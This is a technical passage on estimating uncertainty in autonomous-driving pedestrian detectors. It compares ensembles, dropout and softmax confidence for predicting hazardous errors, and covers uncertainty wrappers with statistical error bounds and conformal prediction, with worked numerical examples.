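Results on pasted objects can be misleading. Blum and colleagues also collected new objects from the web every few months. Between March and June 2019 they improved how they blended the objects into the scenes, and the density method's average precision dropped from 78.9 to 41.9, while that of mutual information changed little, from 52.1 to 54.7. Some of the density method's earlier success probably came from traces of the pasting. Later methods may do better, but a team that tests its detector with pasted deer should also test it with real photographs.

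Dropout also required retraining the network, and its ordinary accuracy, measured by mean intersection over union, fell from 80.3 to 73.8. A car using dropout this way would make more ordinary labelling mistakes but have a better chance of noticing unusual objects. Measures computed only from the features of the already trained network avoid this loss of accuracy.

### When the output is a path

Some newer driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into a path for the car, without separate labels or boxes. The variance formula still applies, now to the car's predicted position. Suppose five networks brake for the dark shape and five drive on at 50 km/h. After two seconds, the car would have travelled about 20 metres if it braked and 28 metres if it did not. The epistemic standard deviation is 4 metres, and the averaged path of 24 metres amounts to partial braking that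 would still hit a person standing 22 metres ahead. The software therefore has to choose between the paths instead of averaging them.

If all ten networks brake, the epistemic estimate is close to zero even when some treat the shape as a person and others as a post. This suits driving, because the disagreement does not affect the decision. The estimate is less useful for choosing which images to add to the training set, because the path does not show what the networks took the shape to be.

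Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that the meaning of an uncertainty measure depends on how the rest of the system uses it. One of their examples is a driving system with a network that forecasts how other road users will move, followed by a planner and a controller. They start from a requirement on the whole system, such as a limit on the probability that the control cost exceeds a chosen threshold, and derive the requirement that the forecaster's uncertainty measure must meet. The forecaster works from the past positions of other road users, so it produces neither a forecast nor an uncertainty estimate for a pedestrian the detector missed.

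### Processing time

Estimating epistemic uncertainty slowed Feng and colleagues' detector to 0.3 scans per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 metres in the 3.3 seconds each scan takes, and they concluded that the method was too slow to use while driving. They used dropout only in three layers near the output, so running only those layers repeatedly might be much faster.

That figure and Kendall and Gal's fiftyfold slowdown both come from a Titan X, a desktop graphics card of the time, not a computer built into a vehicle. A team can estimate the delay for its own chip from the time of one pass. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds and the camera delivers 20 images a second, an ensemble of five networks run one after another needs 100 milliseconds per image, so it can process only every second image.

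## Do epistemic estimates predict hazardous errors better than softmax confidence?

An alarm based on an uncertainty score has to rank the detector's errors above its correct outputs, and errors that can hurt someone above harmless ones. Many studies have tested how well these scores separate errors from correct outputs, mostly on image classification, and epistemic estimates have rarely done better than softmax confidence. Few studies have tested whether the scores rank dangerous errors above harmless ones.

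### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Suppose the detector classifies ten image regions and, when the outputs are ranked from highest to lowest softmax confidence, the fourth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the seven correct outputs gives 21 pairs, and the error has the lower confidence in 17 of them. The AUROC is therefore 17/21, or about 0.81.

The engineer can also set a threshold, so that the car acts on outputs above it and slows down for the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs that pass the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves:

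| Coverage | Errors that pass | Selective risk | Passed errors as a share of all ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 10 of 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The error ranked fourth is the dangerous one, because the car can avoid acting on it only by rejecting seven of the ten outputs.

The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that it gives too much weight to a few confident errors, since one error among three accepted outputs already makes the risk 33%. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They average the last column instead, and show that the result depends only on accuracy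 (acc) and AUROC:

average rate of undetected errors = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

AUROC alone can be misleading because it can fall when a model improves. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 images. An uncertainty score ranks 60 of them above every correct output and ranks the other 40 no differently from correct outputs. The AUROC is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5)/100 = 0.80. Better training then removes 50 of the 60 easily detected errors. The AUROC drops to (10 × 1 + 40 × 0.5)/50 = 0.60, although the new network makes half as many errors and the same 40 remain hard to detect.

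Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a case where AUROC and AURC favored different methods. On two sets of small images, ConfidNet, which trains extra layers to estimate the probability of the true class, had a higher AUROC than the averaged confidence of a network with dropout. But dropout had also made the network more accurate, and the dropout network had a slightly lower (better) AURC on both sets (0.52% against 0.53%, and 6.7% against 7.3%).

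### Errors on familiar images

In their ImageNet benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong classifications from right ones. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. The comparison favoured the methods that sample several predictions, because the researchers tried fourteen ways of turning the samples into one score and kept the best.

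Evidential networks were the exception, with a considerably higher AUROC. They lost this advantage in an abstention test, which measures accuracy after setting aside the most uncertain images, because they classified fewer images correctly in the first place. The formula from Traub and colleagues shows how lower accuracy can outweigh a higher AUROC. The average rate of undetected errors is 1.9% for a network with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, and 3.6% for one with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90.

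Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. The table shows some of their AURC results, in per cent, for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better. In the last three rows, every image from an unknown class counts as an error.

| Test images | Softmax confidence, one pass | Averaged softmax confidence, 50 dropout passes | Mutual information, 50 dropout passes |
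|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| New varieties of known classes | 23.0 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 28.9 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Unknown classes: house numbers | 53.3 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1 | 31.8 | 30.2 |

On all six of the study's test sets of familiar images, averaging over dropout passes helped the convolutional networks, and the averaged confidence ranked their errors better than the disagreement between the passes did.

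Mutual information did worse because, by definition, it misses errors that come from ambiguous images, which are a large share of all errors on familiar images. When every network outputs 0.5, the answer is wrong half the time, but mutual information is zero. The averaged confidence is low in this case, so it gives a warning.

Rounding can also make softmax confidence look worse than it is. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, a computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the top score leads by about 17, so it can't rank outputs with larger leads. For a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 with 16-bit scores, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.95 with 64-bit, a spread far larger than most of the differences between methods. They recommend converting the scores to 64 bits before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant first. A team whose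 car computes at low precision should check this before it adopts an ensemble.

### Errors under corruption and other changes

With dropout, mutual information did worse than averaged confidence in all six of the study's tests of convolutional networks on corrupted images or new varieties of a known class (second and third rows of the table). Epistemic estimates should be most useful in such tests, where conditions differ from those in training. Averaging sometimes made results worse too, raising the AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 1.0% to 1.8% with the pretrained transformer.

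Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed nearly constant for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. They take this as a sign that the estimates remain trustworthy, but risk can rise even when the AUROC is constant. If the AUROC stays at 0.85 while accuracy falls from 78.5% to 25%, the average rate of undetected errors rises from 5% to 31%.

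On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy. One suggested explanation for the difference is the great variety of images in ImageNet. A detector trained on many daytime images and few night-time ones could follow either pattern, so the team has to measure its AUROC separately on night-time images.

Later work has mostly tested scores that a developer can add to a finished network. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared their own score with 19 others on five networks, using corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and unusually hard natural images. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors on three of the networks.

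| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore, based on the nearest training images | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Shin and Kim's combination, CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Distance from the training images is a common epistemic measure. By itself, it was worse than softmax confidence at ranking errors on all three networks, and on the first network it was worse than chance. Networks label many unfamiliar images correctly and make many errors on images that look typical. For example, a detector may find every pedestrian on its first snowy street, but an alarm based on distance would sound throughout.

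Shin and Kim also explain why adding a distance to softmax confidence usually gains little. Most of the variation in a network's features serves to separate the classes, and the softmax output already reflects it. Their method therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them as

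S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w on softmax confidence in the combined score was between 0.70 and 0.95. The gain in AUROC was at most 0.009 on the three networks in the table, and it was largest where softmax confidence was weakest. But the combined score matched or exceeded softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

Other recent studies mostly agree. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a single experiment with one classifier, in which combining feature distance with confidence detected errors less well than confidence alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and finds that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, and that no single score was best in every setting of a medical imaging benchmark.

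Chest X-rays provide a counterexample. In *SpatialUQ* (2026), low softmax confidence predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.378, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.780, and a combination of four signals reached 0.871. Monte Carlo dropout was close to chance at 0.536, so this result doesn't support using disagreement between sampled networks to predict failures. The study defined failures as the 25% of images with the highest Brier scores, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Confident mistakes have the highest Brier scores, so this definition puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage.

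The evidence up to October 2026 therefore favours softmax confidence as the baseline for predicting both ordinary errors and errors under corruption. The evidence against ensembles is weaker than the evidence against distance scores, because Shin and Kim tested no ensembles and Jaeger and colleagues used dropout. The main evidence on ensembles is the ImageNet benchmark, where their AUROC was close to the plain network's.

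### Errors on unknown classes

The pedestrian detector always mislabels a deer because it has no correct label for one. Detecting errors on unknown classes is therefore the same task as detecting unfamiliar objects, which distance methods do well. With the pretrained transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance had a lower AURC than softmax confidence on unknown classes from TinyImageNet (22.2% against 25.5%) and CIFAR-10 (21.9% against 23.8%), but a slightly higher one on house numbers (47.0% against 45.6%).

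The same score raised the AURC on new varieties of known classes from 7.0% to 15.8%, so a team that chose it for its performance on deer would get a worse alarm for people in unusual clothes.

Mutual information had no consistent advantage on unknown classes. It was the best of the three scores in the table on TinyImageNet, but the largest raw score before softmax, which needs only one pass, did better (27.0% against 30.2%). On wildlife camera photographs with some species left out of training, mutual information had an AURC of 21.8%, against 17.5% for the aleatoric part of the entropy formula, the opposite of the order the usual theory predicts. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be distinguished by the benefits that theory predicts for each.

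### From errors to hazardous errors

All of these tests count a person mistaken for a bush and a bush mistaken for a tree as one error each. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight each error by what the car would have to do about it. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If the object doesn't move along the road, the required deceleration is

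a = v² / (2 (R − v t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. At 50 km/h with half a second to react, a person 60 metres ahead requires 1.8 metres per second squared, and one 21 metres ahead requires 6.9. At 15 metres the result is 12, which is more than the 10 that they take as the limit of emergency braking.

One way to measure the effect of detecting an object that doesn't exist is to multiply the average unnecessary braking by how long the error lasts. In one recording, a tracker reported a phantom object for 19 seconds. The braking required was mild, at most 1.6 metres per second squared, but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

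On two large driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. These percentages depend on the thresholds, and the calculation ignores lanes and road boundaries. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding errors worth examining, not for replacing tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

Such a large share of harmless errors matters for every AUROC in this section. AUROC is an average over errors, so it splits exactly into two parts:

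AUROC (all errors) = h × AUROC (hazardous errors) + (1 − h) × AUROC (harmless errors)

Suppose h, the share of errors that are hazardous, is 7%. An uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.90 on harmless errors and 0.50 on hazardous ones gets 0.87 overall. Another with 0.85 on both gets 0.85 overall. The first ranks higher, although it is no better than chance on the errors that can kill someone. A difference of 0.014 in overall AUROC between two methods therefore doesn't show which one the car should use.

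Researchers have proposed several other ways to weight errors. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights objects by how likely they are to affect the driving task. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a measure by Salay and colleagues called incurred severity, which compares the worst harm that could result from the car's action with the worst that could result from a reference system's action. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist increases incurred severity only if the car drives less cautiously around cyclists.

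These measures evaluate detectors, not uncertainty scores. A team could evaluate uncertainty scores on hazardous errors by calculating the AUROC only for missed people who would have required hard braking. It would have to take the score at each labelled person's location, because the detector produces no box for a person it misses.

Very few studies have tested an uncertainty score directly against dangerous outcomes. In medicine, Toure and Stephens's test on retinas counted serious missed cases separately, and their class-specific measure did slightly better than mutual information. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) used a network that chooses steering angles from camera images in a simulator. They ran it 128 times per image with dropout, labelled 200 images by hand for whether the chosen angle would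 take the car off the road, and compared three uncertainty measures. Mutual information did best, with an AUROC of 0.77 for unsafe angles. In a second test, a threshold on mutual information flagged 73% of crashes about three seconds in advance, but it also flagged 28% of the moments that did not lead to a crash.

The warning came early enough to be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds and needs about 21 metres to stop. But the false alarms make it impractical as a trigger for braking. If one moment in 10,000 comes before a crash, only about one alarm in 3,800 would be real. Michelmore and colleagues left out the softmax confidence of a single pass because they considered it a poor indicator, so their experiment doesn't show whether the 128 passes were worth the computation.

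Other work examines how uncertainty affects planning. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, found that a driving system that passed class uncertainty to its planner handled complex simulated scenarios better than one that didn't. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, point out that a detector can be very uncertain about a distant object that has no effect on the car's path, and confident but wrong about something close to the car. Their software generates several plausible versions of the scene, runs the planner on each, and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. The car sends a request to a larger cloud model only if the expected improvement is large enough. In a simulator, this halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with sending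 them at fixed intervals. They did not compare epistemic estimates with softmax confidence as the source of the plausible scenes. If the detector confidently missed a person, that person would probably be absent from every scene.

An alarm should therefore combine the probability of an error with its consequences. Suppose the detector has a 40% chance of being wrong about the species of a roadside bush, where a mistake has a severity of 1, and a 5% chance of being wrong about an empty lane, where a mistake has a severity of 100. The expected harm is 0.4 for the bush and 5 for the lane, so the alarm should prioritize the lane, but any score that ranks only by probability of error would put the bush first. Uncertainty estimates do not include these consequences, which depend on the car's speed, the distance and the planned path.

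### When every network makes the same mistake

The worst case for an ensemble is still when all ten networks output 0.01 for a pedestrian who is there. Suppose each network misses 5% of people on unlit streets. If the misses were independent, all ten networks would miss the same person about once in ten trillion encounters. But if every network learned to classify dark coats as road, and this accounts for four of the five percentage points, all ten miss one person in 25. Training ten more networks on the same images would not change that figure.

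An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC and still miss such errors. If 30% of an ensemble's errors are confident and shared, and their scores look like those of correct outputs, the AUROC can still reach 0.85 when the score ranks the remaining errors perfectly. The softmax confidence of any single member also fails on that 30%, so an epistemic estimate has no advantage there. Distance from the training images may not help either. Shin and Kim state that their method cannot detect an error when the input looks typical of the wrong class. A dark coat with the features of bare road is such an input.

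A team can count these errors in its own detector by running the ensemble on labelled night-time images and recording how often all ten networks are confidently wrong about the same person. But if the people who labelled the training images overlooked pedestrians in dark coats, they will probably overlook them in the test images too, and the count will be zero. The team therefore needs some images for which it knows independently where the people are, for example from a closed test track where colleagues in dark coats stand at measured positions.

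## Can the probability of an error be bounded while the system runs?

A fault tree needs the probability of an error, and a score that ranks errors well doesn't provide it. Engineers can estimate it by counting how often the detector was wrong in similar conditions. Kläs and Sembach (2019) built a method on this idea in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model around a learned component that gives an upper bound on the probability of error for each input. It works with any network because it uses only the component's inputs and outputs and some extra measurements, such as the reading of a rain sensor. The bound is calculated from counted errors, not from disagreement between networks, so a mistake that ten networks share raises it like any other, as long as the labels are right.

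### Three sources of uncertainty

Wrappers use the three sources of uncertainty that Kläs and Vollmer published in 2018 and that Molloy and McDermid adopted. Model fit covers the component's own limits, such as those caused by too little training data. Input quality covers the extra errors caused by rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance covers use outside the conditions the developers planned for. Kläs's overview *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (2018) separates model fit from input quality by subtraction. If the detector misses 1% of people in good conditions and 5% on unlit streets, input quality accounts for four of the five percentage points.

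This classification cuts across the aleatoric and epistemic kinds:

| Source | Aleatoric part for the night-time detector | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | A parked van hides the person, even in daylight | More training images would remove some of the daytime errors |
| Input quality | Too little light reaches the camera | The training set holds few images from unlit streets |
| Scope compliance | Heavy snow hides the person | The training set holds no snow, or the class list has no deer |

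Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, show why even a plain error rate mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They split it into three parts. Two are the gaps between a trained network and the truth that Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish, which count as epistemic. The third is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, which counts as aleatoric. A test set measures only the sum of the three.

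A wrapper bounds the chance of a missed detection on an unlit street, but only retraining can show whether the cause is weak light or a lack of night-time training images.

### Grouping inputs by their conditions

The developers first list quality factors, which are measurable properties of the conditions, such as rain. A sensor can measure rain, and so can a small network trained to recognise it in the image. A decision tree then applies a series of tests to these factors to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates.

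Software chooses the questions using a set of test cases. Suppose the detector makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p) for an error rate p, which gives 0.077 here. Splitting by darkness produces 8,000 day cases with 1% errors and 2,000 night cases with 16%, and the weighted average of the index drops to 0.070. Splitting by rain produces 8,000 dry cases with 3.5% errors and 2,000 wet ones with 6%, and the average hardly changes. The software therefore makes darkness the first question, then repeats the search within each group.

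At runtime the car answers only a few of the decision tree's questions for each image. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), a study of traffic signs, allowed at most eight in a row. Answering them takes almost no computation compared with a second pass through a network, and a safety engineer can read the whole tree and object to a question that makes no sense.

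Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI Models*, built wrappers for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They recorded people up to 25 metres away in many kinds of weather and noted whether the detector found each one. They built the decision trees from 1.2 million cases, with all weather settings equally common so that rare conditions were well represented. For calibration and evaluation they used roughly 400,000 cases each, with weather distributed as in ten years of records.

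One of the example trees splits first by the distance to the pedestrian. When the detector misses the person, a simulator can still supply that distance, but a car on the road cannot. The team can get around this by estimating how likely the detector would be to miss a hypothetical person 21 metres ahead in the present light and rain. That estimate depends only on things the car can measure.

The probability that the lane contains someone the detector missed depends on how often people are in the lane, as well as on the detector's miss rate. Suppose the detector misses at most 5% of people and never reports one in an empty lane. If 1 scene in 100 has a person in the lane, an output of "no pedestrian" is wrong at most about 0.05% of the time, but if 30 scenes in 100 do, the figure is at most about 2%. A team that records "5%" in a fault tree therefore has to state whether it means the miss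 rate or the probability that a "no pedestrian" output is wrong.

The component's own output can also serve as a quality factor, since "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" outputs have different error rates. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, used the output this way for networks that sort blood cells. For one cell type, including the output lowered the wrapper's Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00286, where lower is better. Adding the density of similar cells in the same blood sample helped for some cell types but not others, and made no difference where the network was already very accurate. A team could add an ensemble's epistemic estimate in the same way. The tree would show whether the estimate helps, because the software would split on it only where it separated errors from correct outputs better than darkness or rain did.

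### From four errors to an upper bound

The error rates in the tree are only rough, because the software chose the tree's questions to fit the same cases that the rates were calculated from. The developers therefore run a new set of calibration cases through the finished tree and count the errors in each group again.

Suppose the group "unlit street, dry" holds 2,000 calibration cases and the detector got 4 of them wrong. The observed rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be higher if the team was lucky. The Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method for counts like these, is the error rate u at which 4 or fewer errors would be just barely believable. At 99.9% confidence, that means a probability of one in a thousand:

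Σ_{i=0..4} C(2000, i) uⁱ (1 − u)²⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.001

C(2000, i) is the number of ways to choose which i cases are the errors. The solution is about 0.74%, nearly four times the observed rate. A detector with that error rate would make about 15 errors in 2,000 cases on average, and would make 4 or fewer about once in 1,000 such tests.

If there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.001. For a bound of u = 0.1%, n is ln 0.001 / ln 0.999, or about 6,900 cases without an error. One error raises the required number to about 9,200.

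| Calibration cases in the group | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.74% |
| 6,905 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% | 0.32% |

The first row matters because developers usually set a minimum group size and merge smaller groups. Groß and colleagues used a minimum of 200 cases, so their smallest groups could not have had a bound below 3.4%. Finer groups describe the conditions better but leave fewer cases in each, which loosens the bounds.

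The confidence level applies to the calibration, not to the next image. If a team repeated the whole calibration 1,000 times with fresh cases, the bound for a given group would fall below the true error rate about once. In a tree with 50 groups, the probability that at least one bound is too low can therefore reach 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. A team that wants 99.9% confidence in all the bounds together needs a stricter level for each group, such as 99.998%.

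The bound also depends heavily on the formula used. Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that clusters recorded inputs by the network's internal features and draws a box around each cluster. It accepts the output for a new input if the input's features fall in a box where past outputs were correct. To bound the error rate within a box, they suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one option. It adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of cases and δ is one minus the confidence level. For 4 errors in 2,000 cases, this gives a bound of 4.4%, six times the Clopper-Pearson bound. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3.5 million cases without an error.

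With Bensalem and colleagues' boxes, nobody has to think of the relevant conditions beforehand. However, a dark coat with the same features as bare road would fall in the box for bare road. The researchers also want to bound how often future inputs fall in any confirmed box, but leave combining the two bounds to future work.

### Outside the intended conditions

The bound for a group holds only within the operating design domain, because the calibration cases come from there. A wrapper therefore also estimates the probability that the car has left it. Kläs and Sembach had no way to collect representative cases from everywhere else, so they made the worst-case assumption that every output outside the intended conditions is wrong. If u_q is the bound for the group and u_s the probability of being out of scope, the combined bound is

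u = 1 − (1 − u_q)(1 − u_s)

With u_q = 0.74% and u_s = 2%, the result is 2.7%.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the formula with a network that recognises German traffic signs and reports a 50 km/h limit in each of three cases. The bound on the probability of an error is 0.2% in dry weather in Germany, 1.7% in rain of 7 millimetres an hour, and 100% in New York, although the weather there is dry.

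In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) define certainty as the lowest probability of being correct that one can justify at a given confidence level. An uncertainty bound of 100% therefore means that nobody knows whether the output is wrong, whereas a failure probability of 100% means that it definitely is. They also tie each bound to one safety-critical failure, such as an estimate of road friction that is too low. This suits hazard analysis, because a team could give the guideword "No" (a missed person) a different bound from "As well as" (a person who isn't there).

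The scope estimate is the weakest part of the method. Checking a position against a map of Germany is easy, but the boundary of an operating design domain also includes conditions such as snow and fog, for which the wrapper has to judge how similar the current input is to the development data. No one can count the errors of a similarity score in conditions that nobody sampled. The published evaluations hardly test this part either. The traffic-sign and blood-cell studies both left it out because all their cases came from within the intended scope.

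### Scoring the bounds

In these studies the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). It splits into three terms:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance is e(1 − e), where e is the component's overall error rate, so the wrapper does not affect it. The resolution is the average squared distance between the error rate in each group and e. It is high if the wrapper separates easy conditions from hard ones. The unreliability is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the observed error rate.

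In the example with 8,000 day cases and 2,000 night cases, the variance is 0.0384 and the resolution is 0.0036. If the wrapper outputs 2% by day and 20% at night, when the true rates are 1% and 16%, the unreliability is 0.0004 and the score is 0.0352. If it outputs 10% at night instead, the unreliability doubles to 0.0008, nearly all of it from understating the night error rate. The studies list this share separately as overconfidence, and a safety engineer should look at that figure first. Some unreliability is unavoidable because an upper bound is meant to lie above the observed rate.

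Gerber and colleagues used the score to examine a drawback of decision trees. If the tree splits cases by whether a person is more than 15 metres away, the bound can jump when the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They replaced the tree with five smoother alternatives, including a random forest, which averages many trees, and "soft" trees, which send each case down several branches with different weights. The table shows some of the results, calibrated at 99.99% confidence.

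| Method | Brier score | Variance minus resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The variance was 0.203 for all of them, which corresponds to a detector missing about 28% of the people. The single tree's groups accounted for about 40% of that variance, and its bounds almost never understated the error rate. Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing is a trade-off, and that the random forest's slightly better score doesn't make up for its overconfidence.

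The two middle columns probably exaggerate the difference. The split groups cases that have the same stated probability. A smooth method can give almost every case its own value, and a group of one case has an observed error rate of either 0% or 100%. The resolution then looks perfect, and all the inaccuracy appears as unreliability. This would explain why the soft tree has the best figure in one column and the worst overall score. The total is unaffected, so we can still conclude that the soft trees were worse and the random forest was about as good as the single tree. Finding out whether the forest's values are dangerously low would take a comparison that groups similar values together.

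Wrappers have also done well against deep ensembles, according to the wrappers' developers. Gerber and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Jöckel and Kläs that found wrappers especially useful in non-ideal conditions such as limited training data. They also point out that an ensemble's estimates have no statistical guarantee. Neither do those of the recalibrated ensembles of Heiss and colleagues, whose method looks for the best average estimate, not an upper bound.

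This evidence comes from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that developed the method, and the driving tests used simulated streets or photographs with artificial rain and darkness. It also provides little information about how well the method ranks images by uncertainty. A wrapper gives every image in a group the same bound, so it cannot identify the most doubtful one, whereas an ensemble sometimes can.

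### Several images of the same object

A car's camera records a traffic sign or a pedestrian in many images. Groß and colleagues used photographs of 1,307 German signs, each recorded repeatedly as the car approached, and added realistic bad weather, dirt and blur. They grouped the images in series of ten, and their network misclassified 7.89% of them. Using the most frequent answer so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

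The bounds for the single images then have to be combined into a bound for the majority answer. They can be multiplied only if the errors are independent, in which case two images with a bound of 5% each would give 0.25%. But the same dirt on a sign spoils both images. Groß and colleagues compared several rules and then built a second tree with four new factors: the share of images that agree with the majority, the length of the series, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the images that agree.

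| Bound for the majority answer | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all bounds | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest bound in the series | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest bound in the series | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Second tree with the four factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a slightly better overall score than the bound of the latest image, but its overconfidence is more than a hundred times as high. With the second tree, 65.9% of the cases got the lowest available bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. A wrapper that used one image at a time gave its lowest bound to just over half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high. Two of the factors, the share that agree and the summed certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

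To achieve this gain, the pedestrian detector needs ten images, which take half a second at 20 images a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Even with a bound of 0.72%, up to one answer in 139 could be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, another method with a statistical guarantee, outputs a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how it works with any trained model and produces sets that contain the truth with a probability the user chooses.

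For a target of 99%, a team could take 999 held-out images and score each one as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the true class. The 990th smallest score is the threshold. If that is 0.97, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.03. If the detector gives 0.95 to an empty lane and 0.05 to a pedestrian, the set contains both, and the car can slow down.

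The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 99% probability of being among the lowest 990. This holds whatever the quality of the network, although a poor network produces larger prediction sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

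The 99% is an average over all images, so the network can reach it while failing in the conditions that matter. If one encounter in 50 happens on an unlit street, sets that contain the truth 99.5% of the time elsewhere and 74.5% of the time on unlit streets average 99%. The pedestrian in the dark coat can be among the failures, because if the ensemble outputs 0.01 for a pedestrian who is there, the set contains only "no pedestrian".

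The conformal guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the share of prediction sets that contain the truth varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so roughly one team in six would fall below 87% without knowing it. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor that a team has calibrated. An uncertainty wrapper's confidence level already serves this purpose.

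*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods with each other and with a baseline in which the model estimates its own uncertainty. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates of the probability that a single answer is wrong, which is unsurprising because conformal prediction was not designed to estimate it. For sets of answers, combining the two methods worked best for adapting the sets to the conditions and for keeping the guarantee within particular conditions.

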